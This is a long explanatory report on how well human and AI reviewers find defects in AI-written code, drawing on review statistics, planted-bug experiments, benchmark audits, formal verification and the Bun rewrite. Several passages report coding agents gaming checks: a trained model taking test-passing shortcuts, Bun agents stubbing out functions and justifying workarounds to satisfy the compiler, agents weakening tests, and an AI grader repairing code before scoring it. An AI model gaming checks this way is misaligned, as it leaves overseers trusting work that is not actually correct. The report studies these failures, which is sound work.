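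Most of the drop, though, comes from pull requests getting longer. Based on the study's counts, human comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, with or without detectable AI use. Over the same period, the average reviewed pull request grew from 366 changed lines to 603 without detectable AI use and 772 with it. Some of the added lines may need little attention because the count includes generated files, and AI reviewers may now be making remarks that people used to make.

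*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed another 23%, and the remaining 16% had some recorded human participation.

Much of the difference between the studies comes from what they count. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody approved it. By that rule, the company that doubled its output would have had human review on about 21% of its pull requests in April 2026, not 68%. Duma and colleagues also included unmerged pull requests, and their dataset dates from 2025, before the rise in human review of agents' work that Agarwal and colleagues found.

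In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found a recorded review for 71% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of people's. Human participation was nearly the same, at 30% and 31%. So the 61% figure probably has more to do with where agents are used than with reviewers neglecting agents' work.

The content of the human comments did differ. On agent-written pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Some of what the records count as human review of AI-written code is therefore a person directing the work, who may or may not have read the result.

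None of these figures show how much code people read, because reading leaves no record. If someone reads every line of a change, finds nothing wrong and merges it without comment, GitHub's record is the same as if nobody had opened it. GitHub also records a review when someone approves a change without reading any of it.

### How many defects human reviewers find

Experiments with planted defects avoid that problem. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. People wrote all the code, so the results give a base rate for human reviewers but don't show how well they review AI-written code.

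Every participant's version of the program contained an ordinary bug, which made it work incorrectly in an unusual case, and one of two security flaws. The first was SQL injection, a standard textbook example, in which the program inserted text from the user directly into a database command, so an attacker could add commands of their own. The second was that the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

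After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted defect | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
| Ordinary bug | 146 | 76 (52%) | 0 | 70 |

The two security flaws have the same underlying cause and a similar fix, but reviewers were far better at finding the one they had seen before. Most of those whose code contained the unchecked number still couldn't find it after they knew something was wrong. Some of them had found the ordinary bug and mistook it for the vulnerability.

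The hypothetical example in the discussion of escaped defects assumed that unhurried reviewers find half of the defects they look at. That rate fits the ordinary bug here but is far too high for the unchecked number. Even two reviewers together would catch it only 38% of the time, assuming their misses were independent.

Everyday reviewing could be worse than this, because participants had only one self-contained change to review, with no others waiting, and the researchers excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed it. It could also be better, since a colleague would usually know the surrounding system and none of the participants had seen the code before.

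Recall also depends on what reviewers are looking for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran a similar experiment with 150 participants and asked some of them to focus on security. They report that this request made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the change, did not significantly improve detection further.

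Reviewers who aren't asked to look for security flaws mostly attend to other things. In a study of Chromium, the open-source browser project, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. A person who reads AI-written code for general quality may therefore miss vulnerabilities they would recognise if asked to look for them. Asking takes almost no effort, but it can't help with flaws the reviewer doesn't know how to recognise, and someone who looks only for security flaws may miss other bugs.

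#### Longer changes and faster reading

Busy reviewers have to read faster, and AI-written changes tend to be longer. At the company that doubled its output, the median AI-written pull request after the June 2025 target was 66 lines long, compared with 41 for other pull requests. A reviewer who spends the same time on a median pull request of each kind has to read the AI-written one about 60% faster.

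It is less clear how many more defects that reviewer will miss. The 2021 experiment didn't vary the length of the change, and participants worked at their own pace. The time they took did not significantly predict whether they found the security flaw. This is weak evidence that speed is harmless, because the researchers had already excluded people who skimmed. But it does suggest that spending longer on a review helps little if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for.

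Eye-tracking research suggests the opposite. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which reviewers who spent longer looking at the buggy parts of the code found more bugs. But people tend to stare at a bug once they have spotted it, so the longer look may be a result of finding the bug rather than the cause.

Someone who races through a change will presumably miss things, but we can't tell from these experiments how quickly recall falls. The drop from 50% to 35% for rushed reviewers in the invented example is still a guess.

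### Why AI-written code may be harder to review

#### A polished surface

Bad code written by people often has a confused structure or clumsy names, which can warn the reviewer that the author was unsure of something. The software engineering researcher Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI-written code gives fewer such warnings. A language model builds code out of likely continuations, so its faulty code looks as plausible as its correct code. A human author's faults mostly come from slips and misunderstandings, and a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently has a good chance of noticing them.

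Spinellis offers no measurements. Cotroneo and colleagues found that AI-written code was simpler than human-written code but had more high-risk vulnerabilities, which fits Spinellis's argument. But they examined the code with automated tools and didn't test whether people miss more of the faults in AI-written code.

The 2021 experiment gives some indirect support, since reviewers did much worse on the flaw that didn't match a familiar pattern. If coding agents learn to avoid textbook mistakes, a larger share of the remaining defects will be the kind people are bad at finding. The total number of defects could still fall, and the code would then be safer even though reviewers caught a smaller share of them.

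#### No author who understood the code

A person who changes an unfamiliar program by hand has to understand it first, or the change usually won't work. Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate. Accepting an AI-written change that passes its tests doesn't require that understanding, and people can sincerely but wrongly believe they have it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and Spinellis expects the same with code.

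A reviewer who is puzzled by a line of human-written code can ask the author why it is there, and the answer, or the lack of one, is often revealing. With AI-written code, the person who submitted the change may not know. Many of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues had noticed this problem. The agent can produce an explanation, but that explanation could contain the same error as the code.

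A hypothetical case from Bodkin and colleagues shows how this could go wrong. A team builds a system, mostly written by agents, that runs many AI training experiments and automatically promotes the best result for other teams to use. People review every pull request, and the tests pass. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team lead says the system leaves it out of the ranking, but the system actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team can say whether this has already happened.

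Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test for such gaps by questioning the responsible people without AI assistance. No company has tried this yet, so there are no figures on how often teams would fail, or on how many defects get through because nobody understood the code.

#### Fading practice

People learn to read code critically partly by writing and debugging it themselves. If AI does most of that work, reviewers may lose the skill, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and new developers may never acquire it.

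Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The 2021 experiment on planted flaws also found that people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, though better reviewers may get asked to review more.

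These results are about people learning a skill, and they don't show how quickly experienced engineers lose one or whether reviewing AI-written code is enough to maintain it. At the company that doubled its output, AI was writing most of the code, but the median reviewer still commented on as many pull requests per month as before, so practice in close review hadn't disappeared there. Other engineers seem to have almost entirely stopped looking at code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

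#### Whether people trust AI-written code too much

Automation bias would make all of these problems worse. The best direct test of how reviewers treat AI-written code gives a more encouraging result.

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. In fact, people had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out. Only some participants saw the label on any given passage, so any difference between how they and the others read it must come from the label.

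Participants spent more time looking at a passage when they believed AI had written it, up to 60% more for complex code. But the researchers measured thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between stops, and that distance stayed about the same. Twenty of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Fourteen used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. This suggests that a saved prompt can partly make up for an author who can't explain the code.

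The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the additional time helped them find more. The setting also encouraged care. Participants knew their eye movements were being recorded, and they reviewed four files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. Automation bias is more likely to set in after dozens of approvals in a week. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite, reviewers who believed a patch was machine-generated shifted their attention from the code to the tests. That would be risky with coding agents, which sometimes weaken tests to make them pass.

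Records from the company that doubled its output also suggest that AI-written changes take longer to review. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. The 20% includes time the change spent waiting, so the extra work for reviewers could be smaller.

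If AI-written code does take more work to review, AI both adds changes to the queue and reduces the number reviewers can get through. The team in the earlier example could review 10 changes a day and received 8. If each review took 25% longer, the team could review only 8 a day, and its backlog would grow without limit even if AI hadn't added any changes.

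## Whether checking code is easier than writing it

Reviewers can keep up with a faster writer only if checking a change takes less work than writing it. Many people assume it does, as with a sudoku, which may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. The generation–verification gap is the difference between the work of producing a solution and the work of checking one. If the gap is large for code, an AI reviewer could examine everything an AI writer produces with a fraction of the writer's work. If there is no gap, even an AI reviewer would have to do at least as much work as the writer. The size of the gap depends on what the check is meant to establish.

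### Confirming, refuting and proving

Confirming a result is much easier than producing it when there is a clear rule for what counts as correct. To confirm that a program has correctly sorted one particular list of a million numbers, someone can compare each number with the next and check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Checking the order takes just under a million comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million to produce the list.

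A reviewer, though, has to judge the program rather than one of its results. A single list that the program sorts wrongly, known as a counterexample, is enough to show that it is faulty, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the program on that list. An empty list or one with repeated numbers would be a good first guess. How long the search takes depends on how rare the failures are. A program that goes wrong only on lists of more than a billion numbers could run for years in ordinary use without failing.

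Showing that the program has no defect means showing that it sorts every list. This takes a proof, because there are too many lists to try them all: about 2 × 10⁹⁶ for just ten 32-bit numbers. Suppose the program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those it has already sorted. A single number is already in order. Each insertion keeps the sorted part in order, because the new number goes after everything smaller and before everything larger. No insertion loses or duplicates a number. So a list of any length ends up sorted. The program is only a few lines long, and a proof that covers every detail of the actual code would be longer.

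Code review is mostly a search for counterexamples. Finding one shows that the change is wrong, but the change may still be wrong if the reviewer finds none.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no automatic checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as sorting every list correctly. This holds for any such property that some programs have and others lack.

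Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it sorts every list. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts lists only if P eventually stops. The checker could therefore tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct, as with the sorting program above. It also allows checkers that sometimes answer "don't know", and checkers that reject some correct programs to be sure of never accepting a faulty one. It gives human reviewers no advantage, since there is no known method people could follow to escape the limit. A perfect reviewer for all programs is impossible, but experiments are needed to find out whether an AI reviewer can find most of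 the bugs in ordinary pull requests.

### Finding known bugs on a small budget

Trębacz and colleagues ran one such experiment for OpenAI's December 2025 post on code verification. They started with issues in the company's code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then had a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, examine the code with larger and smaller budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and counted how many of the known issues it found.

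Trębacz and colleagues found that an AI reviewer caught a large share of the severe issues with a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code. Giving the reviewer more tokens mostly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate. Their explanation is that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and a check of each.

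The reviewer found a smaller share of the known issues in code written by Codex than in human-written code, and the share for Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may be harder to check. One possible reason is that a coding agent fixes the obvious faults before it submits the change, so the remaining ones take longer to find. The issues in the two kinds of code may also have differed in difficulty for some other reason. If the result holds, AI review saves less effort on AI-written code, which is where companies need it most.

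The experiment can't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses altogether, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose code contains 100 serious defects, and earlier reviews found 40 of them. A new reviewer that finds 36 of those 40 scores 90%. It might find all of the other 60 or none of them, so its true recall could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. The low end is more plausible than it may look, because the 40 known defects are the ones a similar model could find. If the new reviewer reports something that isn't on the list, a person has to work out whether it is a real defect or a false alarm.

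The study is good evidence that a model needs little effort to find the kinds of fault that models can find, but it doesn't show that establishing that no faults remain is also easy.

### Checking code against what people wanted

In OpenAI's experiment, people had already decided what counted as an issue, but a reviewer of a new pull request first has to work out what the change is supposed to do. Trębacz and colleagues note that automated checks used in training can use extra information about the task, while a reviewer in everyday use has to infer the developer's intentions from incomplete descriptions and changing conventions.

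Checking a solution is usually easier than producing one, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *The Verification Horizon* that the reverse is now true for coding agents, at least when the solution is sophisticated and the check has to be reliable. People can't fully state what they want, and often notice a missing requirement only when they see a program that violates it. Any automatic check therefore only approximates what they want, and a program can pass it without doing what they had in mind.

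Wang and colleagues judge checks by whether they are practical to use at scale, how much of the person's intention they capture, and how hard they are to game.

| Check | Cheap at scale? | Captures intent? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | Only a thin layer | Relatively |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The rating given to human experts seems too high, because reviewers often missed planted bugs in the experiments by Braz and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues support their claims about tests and AI judges with their own experiments.

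#### Passing tests by shortcuts

Coding models learn partly by trial and error. When a model's code passes the tests for a task, training makes similar attempts more likely, so the model can learn to pass tests in ways that nobody wanted. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way and evaluated it on three versions of SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. In 28.6% of its attempts, the model passed the tests after taking a shortcut that their monitoring system flagged, such as looking up the original developers' fix.

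The researchers then trained the model with penalties for flagged shortcuts. The share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The same monitoring system was used for both the penalties and the measurements, so if the model learned a shortcut that the system doesn't recognise, passing attempts that used it were counted as honest successes.

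#### Judging whole projects

Wang and colleagues also asked AI evaluators to judge entire software projects that other models had written from descriptions. For each of 104 tasks, an evaluator scored up to four attempts, and the researchers compared its scores with the results of the original project's test suite.

The first evaluator often read the code without running it and approved plausible code that didn't work. When told to run tests, it focused on individual functions and gave good scores to projects that were broken as a whole, for instance because their parts couldn't load one another. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests.

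Once the evaluator was running tests, better instructions raised how often it picked the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. The strongest of the four models compared, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best attempt 70.4% of the time. Its mistakes were usually mild, with its picks averaging only about 5 percentage points below the best attempt.

These results show that AI evaluators make many mistakes, but they don't show that checking code takes more work than writing it. Wang and colleagues never compare the two directly. Their main worry is also about training, where a model gets far more chances to learn what a check misses than an agent that submits one pull request. The risk is higher in arrangements like OpenAI's, where the agent keeps revising until every AI reviewer approves, because it may end up with code that passes review but is still wrong.

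Wang and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem to support their view that verification falls further behind as models improve. But the theorem applies equally to programs written by a beginner, so it can't support the claim that the gap widens.

The Qwen and OpenAI findings are compatible. Suppose an agent writes a function that applies discounts in an online shop. A reviewer may find within seconds that it crashes when the basket is empty. But if nobody wrote down whether discounts apply before or after tax, the reviewer can't work out which the company wanted, however much computing it uses.

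### Checks that don't depend on reading

Teams can avoid some review work by using oracles such as test suites. These mechanical checks can examine every change without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. The kind of check determines what a pass establishes.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results in the cases tested | Any case that nobody tested |
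| Static analysis | The analyser found no violation of its rules | Faults outside its rules, such as a wrong tax rate |
| Machine-checked proof | The program meets its specification for every input the proof covers | Anything the specification leaves out or gets wrong |

Some static analysis tools look for suspicious patterns and can miss real violations. Others guarantee that a whole class of errors is absent, but reject some programs that would have worked, which is one of the compromises that Rice's theorem allows. The compilers of many programming languages work this way, translating only programs that follow rules that exclude certain errors.

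How a team organises its code also affects how easy the code is to check. The blog post *The Verification Inversion* describes an experiment by Winninger (2026) in which a small AI model searched a Python codebase for eleven planted backdoors, hidden openings for an attacker. It found 6 in the ordinary codebase and 10 when access controls, enforced coding conventions and a small tool for looking up documentation were added. Eleven backdoors in one codebase are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that rules imposed when code is written can make it easier to review.

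### Rewriting Bun with AI

A recent rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how far mechanical checks can replace human reading. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents also ran on an unreleased Claude model, so this is a company's account of its own product.

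The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig. Over 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude working at once produced a change that added just over a million lines. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about a year of working days to read the change once.

#### What the tests could certify

Bun's large existing test suite was written in TypeScript and could check the new version as easily as the old one. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the rewrite only after the suite passed on all six platforms with no tests skipped or deleted. He also checked himself that the tests were really running.

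That was strong evidence that the new version behaved as expected in the tested cases. But by July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team has fixed them all.

Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also did some necessary work. Rust leaves that kind of check out of release builds, so the feature worked in the developers' debug builds but failed for users.

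Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code. It reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an indexing mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig version. Tests that miss a bug in the old program will normally miss an exact copy of it too.

#### What the compiler and the AI reviewers added

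Sumner chose Rust largely because of its compiler. Many of Bun's past crashes came from using memory after the program had released it, or from releasing it twice. Rust's compiler rejects such mistakes in ordinary code. It lifts some of its protections inside blocks marked "unsafe". These blocks make up about 4% of the new code, and many of them are needed because Bun has to work with libraries written in C or C++.

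At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each agent's code. The reviewers saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found bugs that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code had a C library close a connection later, but Rust would have freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again.

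The AI reviewers also helped stop the agents writing the code from cheating the mechanical checks. When told to make the code compile, those agents replaced troublesome functions with stubs, placeholders that don't do the real work, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that both behaviors stopped within a few hours.

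Sumner read much of the code next to the Zig original and checked whether the reviewers were catching discrepancies. But no one could have read a million lines closely in 11 days, so people relied on the tests, the compiler and the AI reviewers for much of the code.

#### How much the Bun case proves

The rewrite seems to work well in practice. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the change. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, which confirms that the new version is in use. The team also added fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs to find any that cause a failure. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to around 15 pull requests.

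But the 19 regressions are only the ones people had found by July, before the first full release of the new version. Sumner also doesn't report how many faults the tests, the compiler and the AI reviewers each caught, so we can't tell how the rewrite would have turned out without AI review.

A translation is also unusually easy to check automatically. The old program shows what the new one should do, and years of tests already exist. When an agent adds a new feature, there is no old version to compare it with, and the agent often writes the tests itself.

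### When tests give the wrong answer

Test suites can also give wrong results for the cases they do cover. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the tests in a widely used coding benchmark of 500 tasks, which engineers had already screened for faulty tests. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task.

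In an audit of coding tasks, 59.4% had serious problems in their tests or description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never specified. For instance, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not mentioned in the description.

OpenAI picked tasks that its model struggled with, so we can't apply the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would be faulty.

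OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Tests that are too weak let defects through, while tests that are too strict only waste effort by rejecting good code. Engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. The engineers examined only tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they would have missed any weak tests the filter overlooked.

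#### Tests compared with maintainers

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Nearly all of these had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

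The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of them had once been merged. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score one could expect and scaled the AI results to match. On that scale, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

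The maintainers rejected some of them for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half contained bugs. The agents also had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

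If maintainers reject almost a third of the changes that their projects once accepted, their decisions aren't a reliable way to judge whether code is correct either. A study that counts defects needs a better standard than whether one maintainer would merge the change.

### AI-written proofs

Machine-checked proofs avoid the main weakness of tests, because they can cover every possible input. The programmer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker verifies every step.

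Code with a machine-checkable proof of correctness is the clearest case where checking is easier than writing. A proof may take weeks to find, but checking it is mechanical. A sound checker rejects any invalid step, whether the proof's author is a person, a careless AI or a dishonest one. A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof and concentrate on the specification.

Proofs have been rare in ordinary software because writing them takes a lot of expert work, but AI may be changing that. *The Verification Inversion* reports results for AxDafny, a system that Breen, Letson and colleagues described in June 2026. AxDafny writes programs and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and uses the verifier's error messages to repair failed attempts. On DafnyBench, a collection of programs that need additional proof steps before the verifier will accept them, it succeeded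 92.7% of the time, 6.5 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The result shows that AI is good at completing proofs, but the benchmark supplies the programs and their specifications, so it doesn't test whether AI can work out what a program ought to do. Breen and colleagues also found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different aspects of the code.

Agents have also worked on much larger verified programs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean, a programming language and proof checker, in six weeks. CompCert has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. As with Bun, the agents had an existing program to follow, but they also had a specification, which most software projects lack.

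#### Wrong specifications

A proof is only as useful as the specification behind it. Suppose someone specifies that a sorting program must return a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The title of *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on how AI-driven verified code generation fails, fits this program.

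A person can read the full specification for a sorting program in a minute and see whether it is right. The specification for a payroll system would have to cover tax rules, part-time contracts and corrections to earlier payments, and could be about as long as the program. Someone would then have to review the specification, which can contain misunderstandings and omissions just as code can.

A team can look for gaps in a specification by writing deliberately wrong programs and checking whether the verifier accepts any of them. The program that returns an empty list would immediately expose the missing requirement. But this is another search for counterexamples, so it finds only the gaps that a person or model tests for.

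## What AI reviewers catch, miss and wrongly flag

Most software has no formal specification, so an AI reviewer usually reads a change and looks for faults, as a human reviewer does. Published figures for the share of known bugs it finds range from 8% to 80%, depending on the model, the kind of bug and what the researchers counted. Estimates of how often it is wrong vary just as widely.

### CriticGPT

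*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first large tests, in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. To make the bugs harder to find, OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques like the ones they preferred.

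For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code without AI help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Raters who didn't know where each critique came from preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, the figure was 63%.

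McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models. Their contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved, but a reviewer who worked on the same project usually would know them.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, and it nitpicked much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues could reduce this by shortening the critiques, but shorter critiques caught fewer real bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

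The programs were short, and the model couldn't look at other files. Real bugs may also differ from planted ones. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use, and that OpenAI's later reviewer needed access to the whole repository and the ability to run code.

However, giving a model more to read can make its reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 350 pull requests, giving them the diff alone, the diff with file contents, or fuller context. Adding unstructured file contents made the models worse at finding problems that depended on the surrounding code. An agent that searches the repository for what it needs can avoid reading most of the irrelevant material.

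### Results that OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI reviewers and publish results from using them. All the figures below are self-reported, and each has a different denominator.

| Company | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36% received comments from the AI reviewer | Pull requests written entirely by Codex |
| OpenAI | 46% led the author to change the code | AI comments on those pull requests |
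| OpenAI | 53% led the author to change the code | AI comments on human-written pull requests |
| Anthropic | 54% received substantive review comments, up from 16% | Anthropic's pull requests |
| Anthropic | Under 1% marked incorrect by engineers | The AI reviewer's findings |
| Anthropic | About a third would have been caught | Bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai |

How often authors change their code after a comment is a rough guide to whether comments are useful. But an author may accept a harmless suggestion because an agent can make the edit in seconds, or ignore a correct one because it isn't worth the trouble. We also can't multiply 36% by 46% to find how many of the Codex pull requests improved, since some may have received several comments. If none had received more than one, about 17 in every 100 would have changed.

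Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes now need follow-up bug fixes. That would be the most direct evidence that fewer defects are getting past review, but they give no number.

The share of code changes at Anthropic that get review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure how many of the comments point to real bugs. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but the true share of incorrect findings could be higher if some engineers ignore them without marking them.

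The reviewer finds more in larger changes. It reports something on 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 findings, and on 31% of those with under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Small changes can still be dangerous. The reviewer once flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it themselves.

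The claude.ai analysis comes closest to measuring recall. Anthropic examined past bugs that had caused incidents and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Anthropic's existing checks had missed them all. The analysis excludes bugs that someone caught before release, and the reviewer may find a larger share of those. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

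OpenAI gave up some recall to avoid wasting developers' time, while Anthropic prioritised recall. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code at Anthropic, explained that choice in a conversation with Osmani that O'Reilly summarised. Wu's team plotted how many bugs Claude found as reviews became more comprehensive, and chose a setting with "very high recall". Wu reasons that a team that depends on AI review will want it to be as thorough as possible.

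### How often developers adopt AI suggestions

Independent data from open-source projects is less favorable to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code, from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Reviewers on GitHub can attach replacement code that the code's author can apply directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the author's later edit moved the line closer to it and the change was still there when the code was merged. By that measure, authors adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

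AI reviewers attached replacement code in 57% of the conversations they started, compared with 21% for human reviewers, who may do so mainly when they are sure of the fix. Developers adopted roughly 14,600 of the 88,000 AI suggestions and 14,500 of the 26,000 human ones, so they had to deal with over three times as many suggestions from AI to adopt about the same number.

An AI suggestion that developers don't adopt can still point to a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had replied to. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and another 16.4% were unnecessary. But in 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in 11.2% the developer said they had fixed it, although the researchers found no matching commit. These cases may not be typical, because about 86% of conversations started by AI reviewers got no reply.

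Almost all the AI reviews in the study were of human-written code. Only 928 conversations began with an AI reviewer commenting on an AI agent's pull request, usually its own. In 30.9% of those, the reviewer's first comments were followed by related code changes with no further discussion, compared with 24.5% when AI reviewed human-written code. OpenAI's figures show the opposite pattern, but the study has few conversations where AI reviewed AI-written code and measures changes differently.

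People reviewing AI-written code exchanged 11.8% more comments per conversation than when reviewing human-written code. Yet related changes followed in only 17.5% of these conversations, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. Some of the extra discussion was wasted. In one example, an agent offered to move some of its changes to a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

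### Tests on known bugs

Adoption rates don't measure how many bugs a reviewer missed. To measure recall, researchers find a fixed bug in a project's history, trace it to the pull request that introduced it, and have an AI reviewer examine that pull request as if it were new.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces the largest benchmark discussed here. Most of the team works at Microsoft, which sells the Copilot software that ran the review agents. The public benchmark contains 1,000 pull requests, each with one known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were reported afterwards. The agents weren't told that a bug existed, and had to rank their findings by severity. A panel of three language models judged whether any of an agent's top five findings matched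 the known bug.

| Model | Findings per review | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs that escaped | All bugs, counting only the top finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 55% | 33% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 59% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 66% | 49% | 37% |
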